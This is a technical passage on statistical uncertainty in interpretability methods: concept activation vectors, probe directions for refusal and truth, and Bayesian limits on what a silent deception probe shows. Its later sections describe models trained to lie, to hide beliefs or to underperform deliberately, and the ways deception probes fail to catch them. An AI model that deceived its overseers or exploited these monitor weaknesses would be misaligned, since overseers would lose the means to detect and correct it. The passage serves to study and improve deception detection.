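Wenkmann and Garreau disagree with Schnoor and colleagues about how to use a fixed number of examples, and the two groups give opposite advice. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 comparison pictures among different numbers of runs and found that the variance of the average TCAV score was roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. They recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, and one large run only for a stable direction. Their argument assumes that the variance of a single run's score hardly depends on how many examples the run uses, in which case splitting the data has no drawback.

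Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the data makes every CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They recommend estimating one CAV and its covariance from all the data, then smoothing the votes. We can compare the options, with ten batches for the batch method, on an image whose true sensitivity equals one standard error of the full-data estimate. This sensitivity is positive, so the correct vote is 1.

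| Method | Average vote | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, ordinary vote | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Ten runs, averaged | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| One run, smooth vote imitating ten runs | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| One run, calibrated smooth vote | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Averaging ten runs makes the vote much more stable, as Wenkmann and Garreau found, but no more accurate, because the average has moved away from the correct answer. A method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance, whatever the correct answer was. Averaging is most useful when the true sensitivity is close to zero and 0.5 is a sensible answer. Even then, one smooth vote gives the same average with less variance and requires training only one CAV.

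The table assumes that the concept examples are split too, as Schnoor and colleagues do. Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same concept examples in every run, which changes the table's comparison. With 50 concept pictures and 2,000 comparison pictures, splitting the comparison pictures ten ways raises the variance of each CAV by only about 22%, because most of the error comes from the 50 concept pictures. All ten runs share that error, so averaging them can't remove it. The split of the comparison pictures therefore matters less than whether the error bar includes the error from the concept pictures, as the formula for $\mathrm{SE}_i$ above does.

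### Error in the concept scores

TCAV tests one concept at a time. Piratla and colleagues estimate the importance of many concepts at once with U-ACE (uncertainty-aware concept explanations). U-ACE gives every image a score for each concept and fits a linear regression that predicts the network's output for a class from these scores. The regression weights measure importance.

The scores come from CLIP, the image-and-caption model, which needs only the name of each concept. If the network's layer reproduces a concept's scores poorly, by the measure described earlier, U-ACE reduces those scores and gives them a larger error. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the average error for concept $k$, and $b_k$ the concept's regression weight. An error of $\epsilon_k$ in the score changes the prediction by $b_k\epsilon_k$. To keep this change small, U-ACE gives $b_k$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/\epsilon_k^2$.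 The posterior has the same exact form as in the earlier linear regression, except that each concept now has its own prior precision, $\epsilon_k^2/\lambda$, which grows with the error in its scores. U-ACE chooses $\lambda$ and the noise variance to fit the data.

Suppose two concepts have uncorrelated scores, the data give each weight a precision of 10, and both weights would be 1 without a prior. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a concept with an error of 0.1 has a prior precision of 1, so its weight shrinks to $10/11 \approx 0.91$. A concept with an error of 0.5 has a prior precision of 25, so its weight shrinks to $10/35 \approx 0.29$.

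Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on a network that classifies scenes, with 730 candidate concepts and two sets of test images. They ranked the concepts by importance and compared the ranks with those from a regression on human labels. For the 20 concepts this regression ranked highest, U-ACE's ranks differed by an average of 0.09 on one image set and 0.11 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. TCAV's ranks differed by 0.13 and 0.41. When the researchers replaced U-ACE's prior with that of a standard Bayesian regression, the differences rose to 0.39 and 0.40, so U-ACE's small differences depended on its prior.

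Stronger regularisation achieved much of the same improvement without error estimates. One rival method, also a linear model on concept scores, improved from 0.19 and 0.20 with default settings to 0.12 and 0.11 with a stronger penalty, almost as good as U-ACE. However, its importance ranks then differed by 0.46 between the two image sets, compared with 0.19 for U-ACE. On an ImageNet classifier, U-ACE placed a known misleading cue, such as snow for "shovel", among its top ten concepts for 25 of 40 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for two rival methods. On the bird photographs, U-ACE had no clear advantage, and TCAV, which used human concept labels, agreed better with the reference.

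U-ACE also gives sensible results when the test images lack a concept. In a small experiment, a network learned to separate red and green images from blue and white ones. When the test images contained no red, most methods assigned red and green different importance, although the network relied on both. U-ACE gave red a wide error bar, and the difference between red and green was not significant. But U-ACE ranks concepts by the posterior mean divided by the standard deviation, which is close to zero both for a concept that doesn't matter and for one that the data provide no information about, so a reader needs the interval as well as the rank to tell them apart.

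### A gradient is not an intervention

All of these error bars describe how well the data determine a sensitivity or a regression weight. Neither quantity shows what would happen if the concept itself changed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define that effect as

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)],$$

where $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image while leaving everything else the same. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, using pictures in which 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its classification. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, yet its TCAV score was 1.0.

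This can happen in a model with two coordinates. Let the first be 1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal, and the second 1 for green and −1 for red. Suppose the output depends only on the first, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$. With equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, green bars have an average orientation of 0.8 and red bars −0.8, so the difference in means for "green" is $(1.6, 2)$. The output's sensitivity to this direction is then 1.6 for every image. More data of the same kind would shrink the standard error and push the calibrated probability towards 1, making the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the green and red examples had equal shares of vertical bars, the direction would be $(0, 2)$ and the sensitivity would be zero.

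*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a similar error with synthetic images. The CAV for "red" overlapped with the CAVs for other concepts, and red received a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although the network's classifications suggested that it did not use colour.

Sensitivity can also miss a concept that the network uses, because a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose stripes raise the zebra score only up to a certain point. A picture past that point would have zero sensitivity to stripes, even though removing all of them would lower the score.

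When researchers can edit the inputs, they can measure the causal effect directly by averaging the change in output over pairs of original and edited images, with an ordinary standard error. Photographs are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to create the pairs, but such a model can reproduce correlations in the data, for example by adding cars whenever it adds bicycles.

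Researchers also have to decide which other features may change when the concept does. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. For young women without make-up, the estimated effect of adding it was larger when the calculation let make-up alter the appearance of the nose and eyebrows than when it held them fixed. The two calculations measure different causal effects, so estimating either one more precisely would not make them agree.

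## What the error bars leave out

The error bars described so far show how much an estimate would change with a new sample, or how uncertain it remains given a prior. They all take the dataset, the definition of the concept and the class of probes as given. Changing any of these can move the estimate far outside its interval.

The direction estimated for refusal can depend heavily on how refusal is defined. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, as differences in means. One definition compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. Another uses the same baseline but replaces the harmful requests with harmless ones that the model refused by mistake. Both directions were fairly stable across separate samples, with mean cosines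 of 0.92 for the first definition and 0.77 for the second, but the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10. The first direction probably reflects harmfulness as well as refusal, which no error bar around it would show.

The comparison examples also help define a concept activation vector (CAV). *Explaining Explainability* describes CAVs for features of skin lesions. The classifiers for these medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking the feature.

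### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Failure | Meaning | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The estimate differs from what unlimited data would give | A direction from 100 statements per class is 49 degrees off | More data |
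| Misspecification | No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | A linear probe can't combine "city matches country" with "not" | A wider class of probes |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two neurons carry the same signal | A different kind of data, or a justified restriction |
| Mismatch | The measured quantity is not the one in the claim | Colour gets a TCAV score of 1.0 in a network that ignores colour | Measuring what the claim is about |

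More data of the same kind reduces some estimation error but no other kind of error. The Dead Salmons paper counts differences between datasets as estimation error, and these shrink only if the researcher adds datasets. It also counts the failure to correct for multiple tests, and a researcher who tests 32 layers without a correction will get false positives at the same rate no matter how many statements the dataset contains.

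With the other three failures, more data can make matters worse because it narrows the interval around a wrong or arbitrary answer. Comparing the network with randomised copies reveals some mismatches, but doesn't help choose between explanations that fit equally well.

### Two pathways to one output

Identifiability means that unlimited data of the given kind would determine a single answer. The Dead Salmons paper shows how it can fail in a system small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1. Therefore $Y = X$, and either node alone would be enough to produce this output.

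A researcher wants to know which nodes form the circuit. The candidates are neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. To test a candidate, the researcher fixes the nodes outside it at 0 and compares the candidate's output with that of the full system. The researcher can also set a node in the full system to a chosen value and check whether the candidate predicts the result. Changing a node outside the candidate does not change its prediction.

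| Circuit | No intervention | $A$ set to 0 | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | wrong if $X=1$ | wrong if $X=1$ | always wrong | wrong if $X=1$ | always wrong |
| $A$ | right | wrong if $X=1$ | right | right | wrong if $X=0$ |
| $B$ | right | right | wrong if $X=0$ | wrong if $X=1$ | right |
| Both | right | right | right | right | right |

Without interventions, three circuits fit perfectly, and a billion more inputs would not separate them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because it leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$ and discards the only circuit that also predicts the results of the interventions. Two interventions settle the question. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 rules out $B$ alone, and setting $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 rules out $A$ alone.

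A researcher who has not intervened on the network should report that it may represent the concept in $A$, $B$ or both. Someone told only about $A$ would expect switching it off to stop the output, but $B$ would keep producing it.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the ambiguity. If two explanations $e$ and $e'$ give the data the same probability, Bayes' theorem leaves their odds unchanged:

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{data})}{P(e' \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(e)}{P(e')}.$$

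Suppose the researcher expects small circuits, and assigns prior probabilities of 0.05 to neither node, 0.45 to $A$ alone, 0.45 to $B$ alone and 0.05 to both. A single input with $X = 1$ rules out the empty circuit. The probabilities of the other three become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, and stay there however many inputs follow. The posterior almost excludes the correct circuit, which contains both nodes, only because of the prior. The Dead Salmons paper notes that a posterior remains spread out when a question is unidentified, which would let the researcher see the problem, but this happens only if the prior was spread out over the tied explanations. A simple check is to change the prior and see whether the answer changes.

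The remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. When the system itself has redundant pathways, the researcher needs interventions that separate them, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so. With probes, the ambiguity often arises because many weight vectors fit the same labels. A penalty or a simpler class of probes can narrow the choice, but the report should state that restriction as an assumption.

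### One concept in different datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimated CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. The CAVs recognised their concepts well within their own collections, with mean scores of 0.92 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the two CAVs for the same concept had a mean cosine of only about 0.08. Random directions in the 512-dimensional layer used typically have cosines about 0.04 above or below zero.

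The likely cause is that the photographs differ in more than the concept. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. Some of the gap may also be sampling error, since weight vectors are unstable. The cosine between CAVs from two halves of the same collection would show how much. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed, so their error bars cover neither source.

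Two probes can also agree even when the cosine between their weights is low. Suppose an activation has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100, 1 and 1, and two probes have weights $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$. The cosine between the weights is 0.10, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.92 because the first coordinate varies much more than the others.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore compare probes by a Mahalanobis cosine,

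$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variance in how well truth probes transferred from one dataset to another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds. One of the two probes had been trained on the test domain and was nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores matched it had to do well too.

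For refusal, sampling error can be separated from differences between datasets. Joad and colleagues drew 100 samples, each with 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones, from a pool of about 20,000. The resulting directions had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. Their mean cosine with a direction from XSTest, a separate dataset designed to provoke mistaken refusals, was 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 0.96 removes the samples' sampling error and gives 0.73, so an angle of about 43 degrees remains, which a bootstrap on either dataset alone would miss.

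The evidence on truth is more disputed. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered a question correctly, using seven question sets that included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had weight vectors with cosines below 0.5, and probes trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. When they restricted the probes to few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. They conclude that truth has a separate geometry in each task.

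Ying and colleagues infer instead that a general truth direction exists alongside specific ones, and that training a probe on a single domain fails to find it. Their probes transferred well between five types of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. They mostly failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match the user's. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

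Joint training can succeed whether the network has one general truth direction or a separate direction for each task. If each task has its own direction, and activations from other tasks hardly vary along it, the sum of these directions will work on every task. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven weight vectors worked about as well as training on all seven sets. Ying and colleagues say their general directions may also be combinations of specific ones. Testing on a new kind of task can distinguish the two explanations, because only a truly general direction should work there. Results so far are mixed, with good transfer between similar kinds of truth and poor transfer to more distant ones.

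The answer may also depend on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements got negated statements backwards in early layers but classified them well in the middle layers.

Directions for different types of deception overlap only partly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared cases where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was instructed to deceive with cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. Over the response tokens, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.01. A model's "deception direction" is therefore well defined only if you specify at least the type of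 deception and the token position. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the scores of probes for different types of deception can even be negatively correlated (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026).

### Other layers and neighbouring concepts

Even with one dataset, the conclusion can depend on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* describes a network trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes. Probes could decode shape at every layer with more than 93% accuracy, but for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. In ResNet-50, the CAV for "striped" seemed to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

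To measure how often layers disagree about a concept's influence, the researchers counted how many layers put it on the same side of the average for random CAVs. They converted the count to a score from 0, where the layers are evenly split, to 1, where they all agree. The mean was 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for ResNet-50. Most concepts were therefore fairly consistent across layers, but 23% of cases for the synthetic images and 14% for ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. An interval for one layer doesn't measure this variation. The disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since a CAV at a later layer may capture a different aspect of the concept.

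A CAV may also represent more than its label. The same researchers trained three networks on images in which red and triangles were unrelated, partly linked, or always together. As the link grew stronger, the cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose, until the two were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's CAV. Colours that couldn't occur together had CAVs with negative cosines, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". When red and triangles always occur together, more such images can't separate the two concepts, but images of red squares could if the network responds to them differently than to red triangles.

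### Several directions for one behaviour

Sometimes several directions within a single dataset each predict the concept well. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to each other, predicted truth well in every domain. Bootstrapping the first probe would produce a cone around the first direction and miss the other four.

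*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a continuous range of directions that each control refusal, and calls this range a cone. The cones in earlier sections instead describe uncertainty about a single direction.

Intervening doesn't always single out one direction either. Luikham took two deception directions found at the last prompt token, one from instructed deception and one from spontaneous deception, and subtracted each while the model responded to scenarios where it had fabricated something. Subtracting the direction from instructed deception made 97% of responses honest and subtracting the other made 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The effect was clear, though there were few scenarios. Yet the two directions were almost perpendicular, at least at a layer slightly after the ones where Luikham intervened.

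Joad and colleagues estimated a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request, such as hate speech, incomplete questions, and tasks the model can't do. The cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts, but also at least 93% of harmless ones. Because the model refused nearly everything, this test could hardly reveal differences between directions. Removing directions showed that they are not interchangeable, although the first test had made them seem so. Removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one estimated from all 11 categories together stopped 81%.

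Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why many directions can have the same effect. For a small step, adding a vector $v$ to an activation changes the model's output by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

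$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. An observer who sees only the output can't tell which one the researcher added.

The argument requires such a $v_0$ to exist, which isn't guaranteed because a language model has many more possible output tokens than activation coordinates. The same $v_0$ would also have to work for every prompt, even though $J$ changes with the input. In practice, it is enough that many directions have very little effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. The outputs changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. This fits their argument, but the outputs could also have stayed nearly the same because the original steering vectors had little effect, so the result needs a comparison with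 no steering.

Whether a direction is identifiable depends on its definition. The difference in means between two specified groups of activations is always a single vector, and more data will give a more precise estimate of it. But there may be no unique direction that the network uses for politeness.

### Combining several datasets

A researcher who wants a conclusion that holds beyond one dataset can collect several and use a hierarchical model. If $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimate from dataset $j$, the model is

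$$\hat\theta_j = \theta + b_j + e_j, \qquad b_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_b^2), \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal N(0, s_j^2).$$

Here $\theta$ is the average over all datasets of this kind, $b_j$ is dataset $j$'s deviation from that average, and $e_j$ is sampling error. Adding statements to each dataset reduces $s_j$, but only adding datasets reduces the uncertainty about $\theta$ that comes from $b_j$.

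Suppose that a truth probe beats a text-only baseline by 12, 20 and 28 percentage points on three datasets, each with a standard error of 2. The average is 20 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 22 if the researcher ignores the differences between datasets. But the three results have a standard deviation of 8, far more than sampling error can explain. Subtracting the sampling variance gives a variance between datasets of $\sigma_b^2 \approx 64 - 4 = 60$, so $\sigma_b$ is about 7.7. The table shows 95% intervals for this case and for more datasets with the same average and spread.

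| Datasets | $\sigma_b$ | Average advantage | Result on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 to 50 | 0 to 40 | −20 to 60 |
| 10 | 5.1 to 14 | 14 to 26 | 1 to 39 |
| 30 | 6.0 to 11 | 17 to 23 | 3 to 37 |

Three datasets barely constrain $\sigma_b$, because their results contain only two independent differences. Quadrupling the statements in each dataset would halve the standard errors but narrow the interval for the average by only about 2%. A Bayesian version needs a prior for $\sigma_b$, and with so few datasets that prior largely determines the upper end of the posterior. The values in the last column also stop shrinking at some point, because a new dataset could differ from the average even if the researcher knew the average exactly.

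The same approach works for directions. In the refusal study, directions from the same category had cosines of about 0.98, and those from different categories about 0.5. If the differences between categories and the sampling errors all point in unrelated directions, then about 50% of a direction's squared length is common to all categories, 48% is specific to its category and 2% is sampling error. A direction from one category is then 45 degrees from the common direction. Unlimited prompts in that category would reduce the angle only to 44 degrees, while averaging over ten categories with 32 prompts each would reduce it to about 18.

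These shares are rough. Ten of the 11 categories use the same harmless prompts, which makes the common part look larger. Some categories have fewer than 50 refused prompts, so samples of 32 must overlap, which raises the cosine within a category. The categories also form clusters, and safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of impossible tasks.

A hierarchical model also assumes that the next dataset will resemble those already collected. The five types of truth that Ying and colleagues studied would have given a small $\sigma_b$ for transfer between them, and so a narrow predicted range for a sixth type, but the result for sycophantic lying would have fallen far outside that range.

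### When a stable probe is enough

One may object that a probe with accurate and stable predictions can be useful even if many other directions would work equally well, so a unique direction is often unnecessary. Ying and colleagues' results support this for monitoring, since their general truth direction predicted truth across domains. However, adding that direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while adding most of the specific directions slightly improved it.

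The objection holds if the claim is only about prediction and the new inputs resemble the test data. All the well-fitting probes then give nearly the same scores, so it doesn't matter which one the researcher picked. For example, the scores from the probes with weights $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have a correlation of 0.92. But if a new kind of text raised the variance of the second and third coordinates from 1 to 100, the correlation would fall to 0.10. The two probes would then disagree on many inputs, and the researcher could not tell from the old test data which was right.

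Without new labels, a researcher can check whether the choice of probe direction matters by training several probes that fit the labelled data equally well but have different directions, then comparing their scores on inputs from the intended use. If the scores diverge, the choice matters and the researcher needs labels for those inputs. If the scores agree, the choice matters less, but the probes could still share a mistake, for example if they all learned the same feature of the wording.

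The objection fails for claims about what the network uses or what removing a direction will do. Eleven refusal directions that looked equivalent when added gave very different results when removed, so an accurate probe would have been a poor guide to which one to remove.

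## How probe uncertainty changes a safety conclusion

Suppose a developer runs a deception probe while a model works through high-stakes tests. The probe's score never crosses the alarm threshold, and the developer concludes that the model is not deceptive. The strength of this evidence depends on the probe's detection rate, which is the share of deceptive responses that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of honest responses that do. The conclusion also depends on how probable deception was before the tests.

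Take a prior probability of 10%, a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and assume that a deceptive model would deceive in every test. After one silent reading, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.006.$$

The probability of deception has fallen from 10% to about 0.6%.

### From one silent reading to ten

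In practice, the detection rate is an estimate too. Suppose a researcher tried the probe on 20 deceptive responses and it caught 19. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for the detection rate is a Beta(20, 2) distribution. Its mean is 20/22, or 0.91, so the average miss rate is 0.09 instead of 0.05. After one silent reading, the probability of deception is now 1.0%, close to the earlier 0.6%.

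The difference becomes enormous with more readings. If the detection rate is exactly 95% and misses are independent, the chance of missing a deceptive model ten times in a row is $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$. If the rate is uncertain, and the readings are independent once the rate is given, we have to average over the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)^{10}\big] = \frac{2 \cdot 3 \cdots 11}{22 \cdot 23 \cdots 31} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

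where $r$ is the detection rate. This is about 2.5 million times larger. Most of it comes from low detection rates that 19 hits in 20 make improbable but don't exclude. If we learned that a deceptive model had escaped ten times, our expected detection rate would drop from 91% to 63%.

Even so, if the probe detected no deception in ten readings, the probability of deception would be only 3 in 100 million. That number is not credible, because calculating it requires assuming that the 20 test responses are a random sample of the deception this model would produce.

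### When the probe may not work on this model

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the probe does not transfer to the model, meaning that it fires at its false alarm rate of 1% whether or not the model is deceiving. The probability that the probe does not fire in any of ten readings from a deceptive model is then about $0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.09$. Almost all of this probability comes from the case where the probe does not transfer.

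| Assumption | After one silent reading | After ten | Limit with more readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate known to be 95% | 0.6% | $1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 |
| Detection rate learned from 19 hits in 20 | 1.0% | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of no transfer | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The last row stops falling because readings from a probe that doesn't work are equally likely from honest and deceptive models. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of deception and $t$ the probability that the probe doesn't transfer, the odds of deception can never fall below

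$$t \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = 0.1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{90}.$$

Measuring the detection rate on 1,000 deceptive responses instead of 20 would not lower this floor, and neither would 1,000 more silent tests. To get the probability of deception below 0.1%, the developer would need $t$ to be below 0.9%.

The floor is exact only if a probe that fails to transfer provides no information. If such a probe still caught 30% of deceptive responses, further silent readings would continue to lower the probability of deception, though more slowly. However, the calculation also assumes that a deceptive model deceives in every test, which favors the probe. If the model deceived in only one test in ten, ten silent readings would leave a 3.9% probability of deception, even if the probe were certain to transfer and its detection rate were exactly 95%.

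### Detection rates in published tests

The 95% and 1% resemble the best-known result for deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive while producing simple factual statements. They trained a logistic probe to tell which instruction the model had received, using only the tokens before the end of the statement so it could not rely on whether the statement was true. They reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

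Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. Correcting this error lowered the detection rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. In our example, if the probe did not flag deception in one reading, the probability of deception would be 2.9% at the corrected rate, compared with less than 0.5% at the original rate.

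Detection also varies with the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B-IT. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions averaged 0.689, and scored 0.374 on a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right.

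A good ranking of responses does not guarantee a good detection rate either. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on cases where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The probe ranked lies above honest answers with a score of 0.936. But with a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. When the researchers set the threshold separately for each dataset, to flag 1% of its honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies. At those rates, if a response has a 10% chance of being deceptive and the detector doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 5.6%.

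The weakest results come from models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models, including some that assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others that deliberately do badly at mathematics questions in English. They kept only responses where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for each model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that raise no alarm. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction and 0.52 on the models trained to lie. If the false alarm rate was still 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means a detection rate of about 5%. The absence of an alarm would then lower the probability of deception from 10% to 9.6%.

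The ranking score fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a better threshold would recover some of the loss. The probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide information about the user's gender, so the training was not the only cause.

An unflagged answer is also weaker evidence of honesty if the model might deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but not false answer to each of 97 questions. A truth probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. At these rates, the probability of deception after one unflagged answer is 2.3% if a deceptive model would lie, and 6.3% if it would mislead without lying. Training the probe on short dialogues instead of isolated statements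 raised detection of misleading answers to 74% and cut false alarms to 7%.

### Moving a probe to another model

A developer who replaces a model might want to reuse the old model's probe on the new one. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tried this with six models from four families. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through the old and new models, found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. For properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, the best transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the new model.

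For sycophancy, the scores of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and those of difference-in-means probes from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the drop occurred because the two models gave in to the user on different prompts, so even a probe that carried over perfectly would have made mistakes. Sycophancy and deception are both properties of a model's behaviour, so a deception probe seems more likely to resemble the sycophancy probes than the probes for harmful requests.

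Other results are more encouraging. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models to lie and found that detection tended to be better in more capable models. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed honesty and dishonesty, and it scored 0.971 on a separate set of lies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct told under system prompts used nowhere else in their study. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used a language model to pick the directions of variation whose most extreme examples suggested a general form of deception, then trained probes only on those directions. This closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data for a dataset about reports of insider trading, but only 25% for one about deliberate underperformance.

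Given this record, a 10% chance of no transfer looks optimistic. Starting from a uniform prior, we would estimate 10% if the probe had transferred in all eight comparable cases. If the chance of no transfer were 50%, the probability of deception would be at least 5.3%.

### What counts as an example of deception

All of these detection rates assume that researchers can tell which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers mostly can't do this for the cases that matter most. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, as a poker player does when bluffing. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to an opossum playing dead, which isn't strategic in this sense. A detector that works on one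 kind of behaviour may not work on the other.

Role-play creates another ambiguity. One test in a widely used honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its posture and gaze, as if writing a story. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Its false statements about its identity may therefore have been sincere.

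Using a model's written reasoning to label its responses helps with current models. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest if the deception never appears in the reasoning, so a probe that passed such a test might detect only deception that the model spells out. Training a model to hold a known false belief doesn't avoid the problem, since the researcher still has to check that the model holds the belief.

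Labels can also be wrong simply because the dataset's official answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check a dataset in which models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. The checker disagreed with the official correct answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of these disagreements may be the checker's mistakes. But if a third of the responses labelled as lies were not lies, even a perfect detector would appear to catch only about two thirds of the lies.

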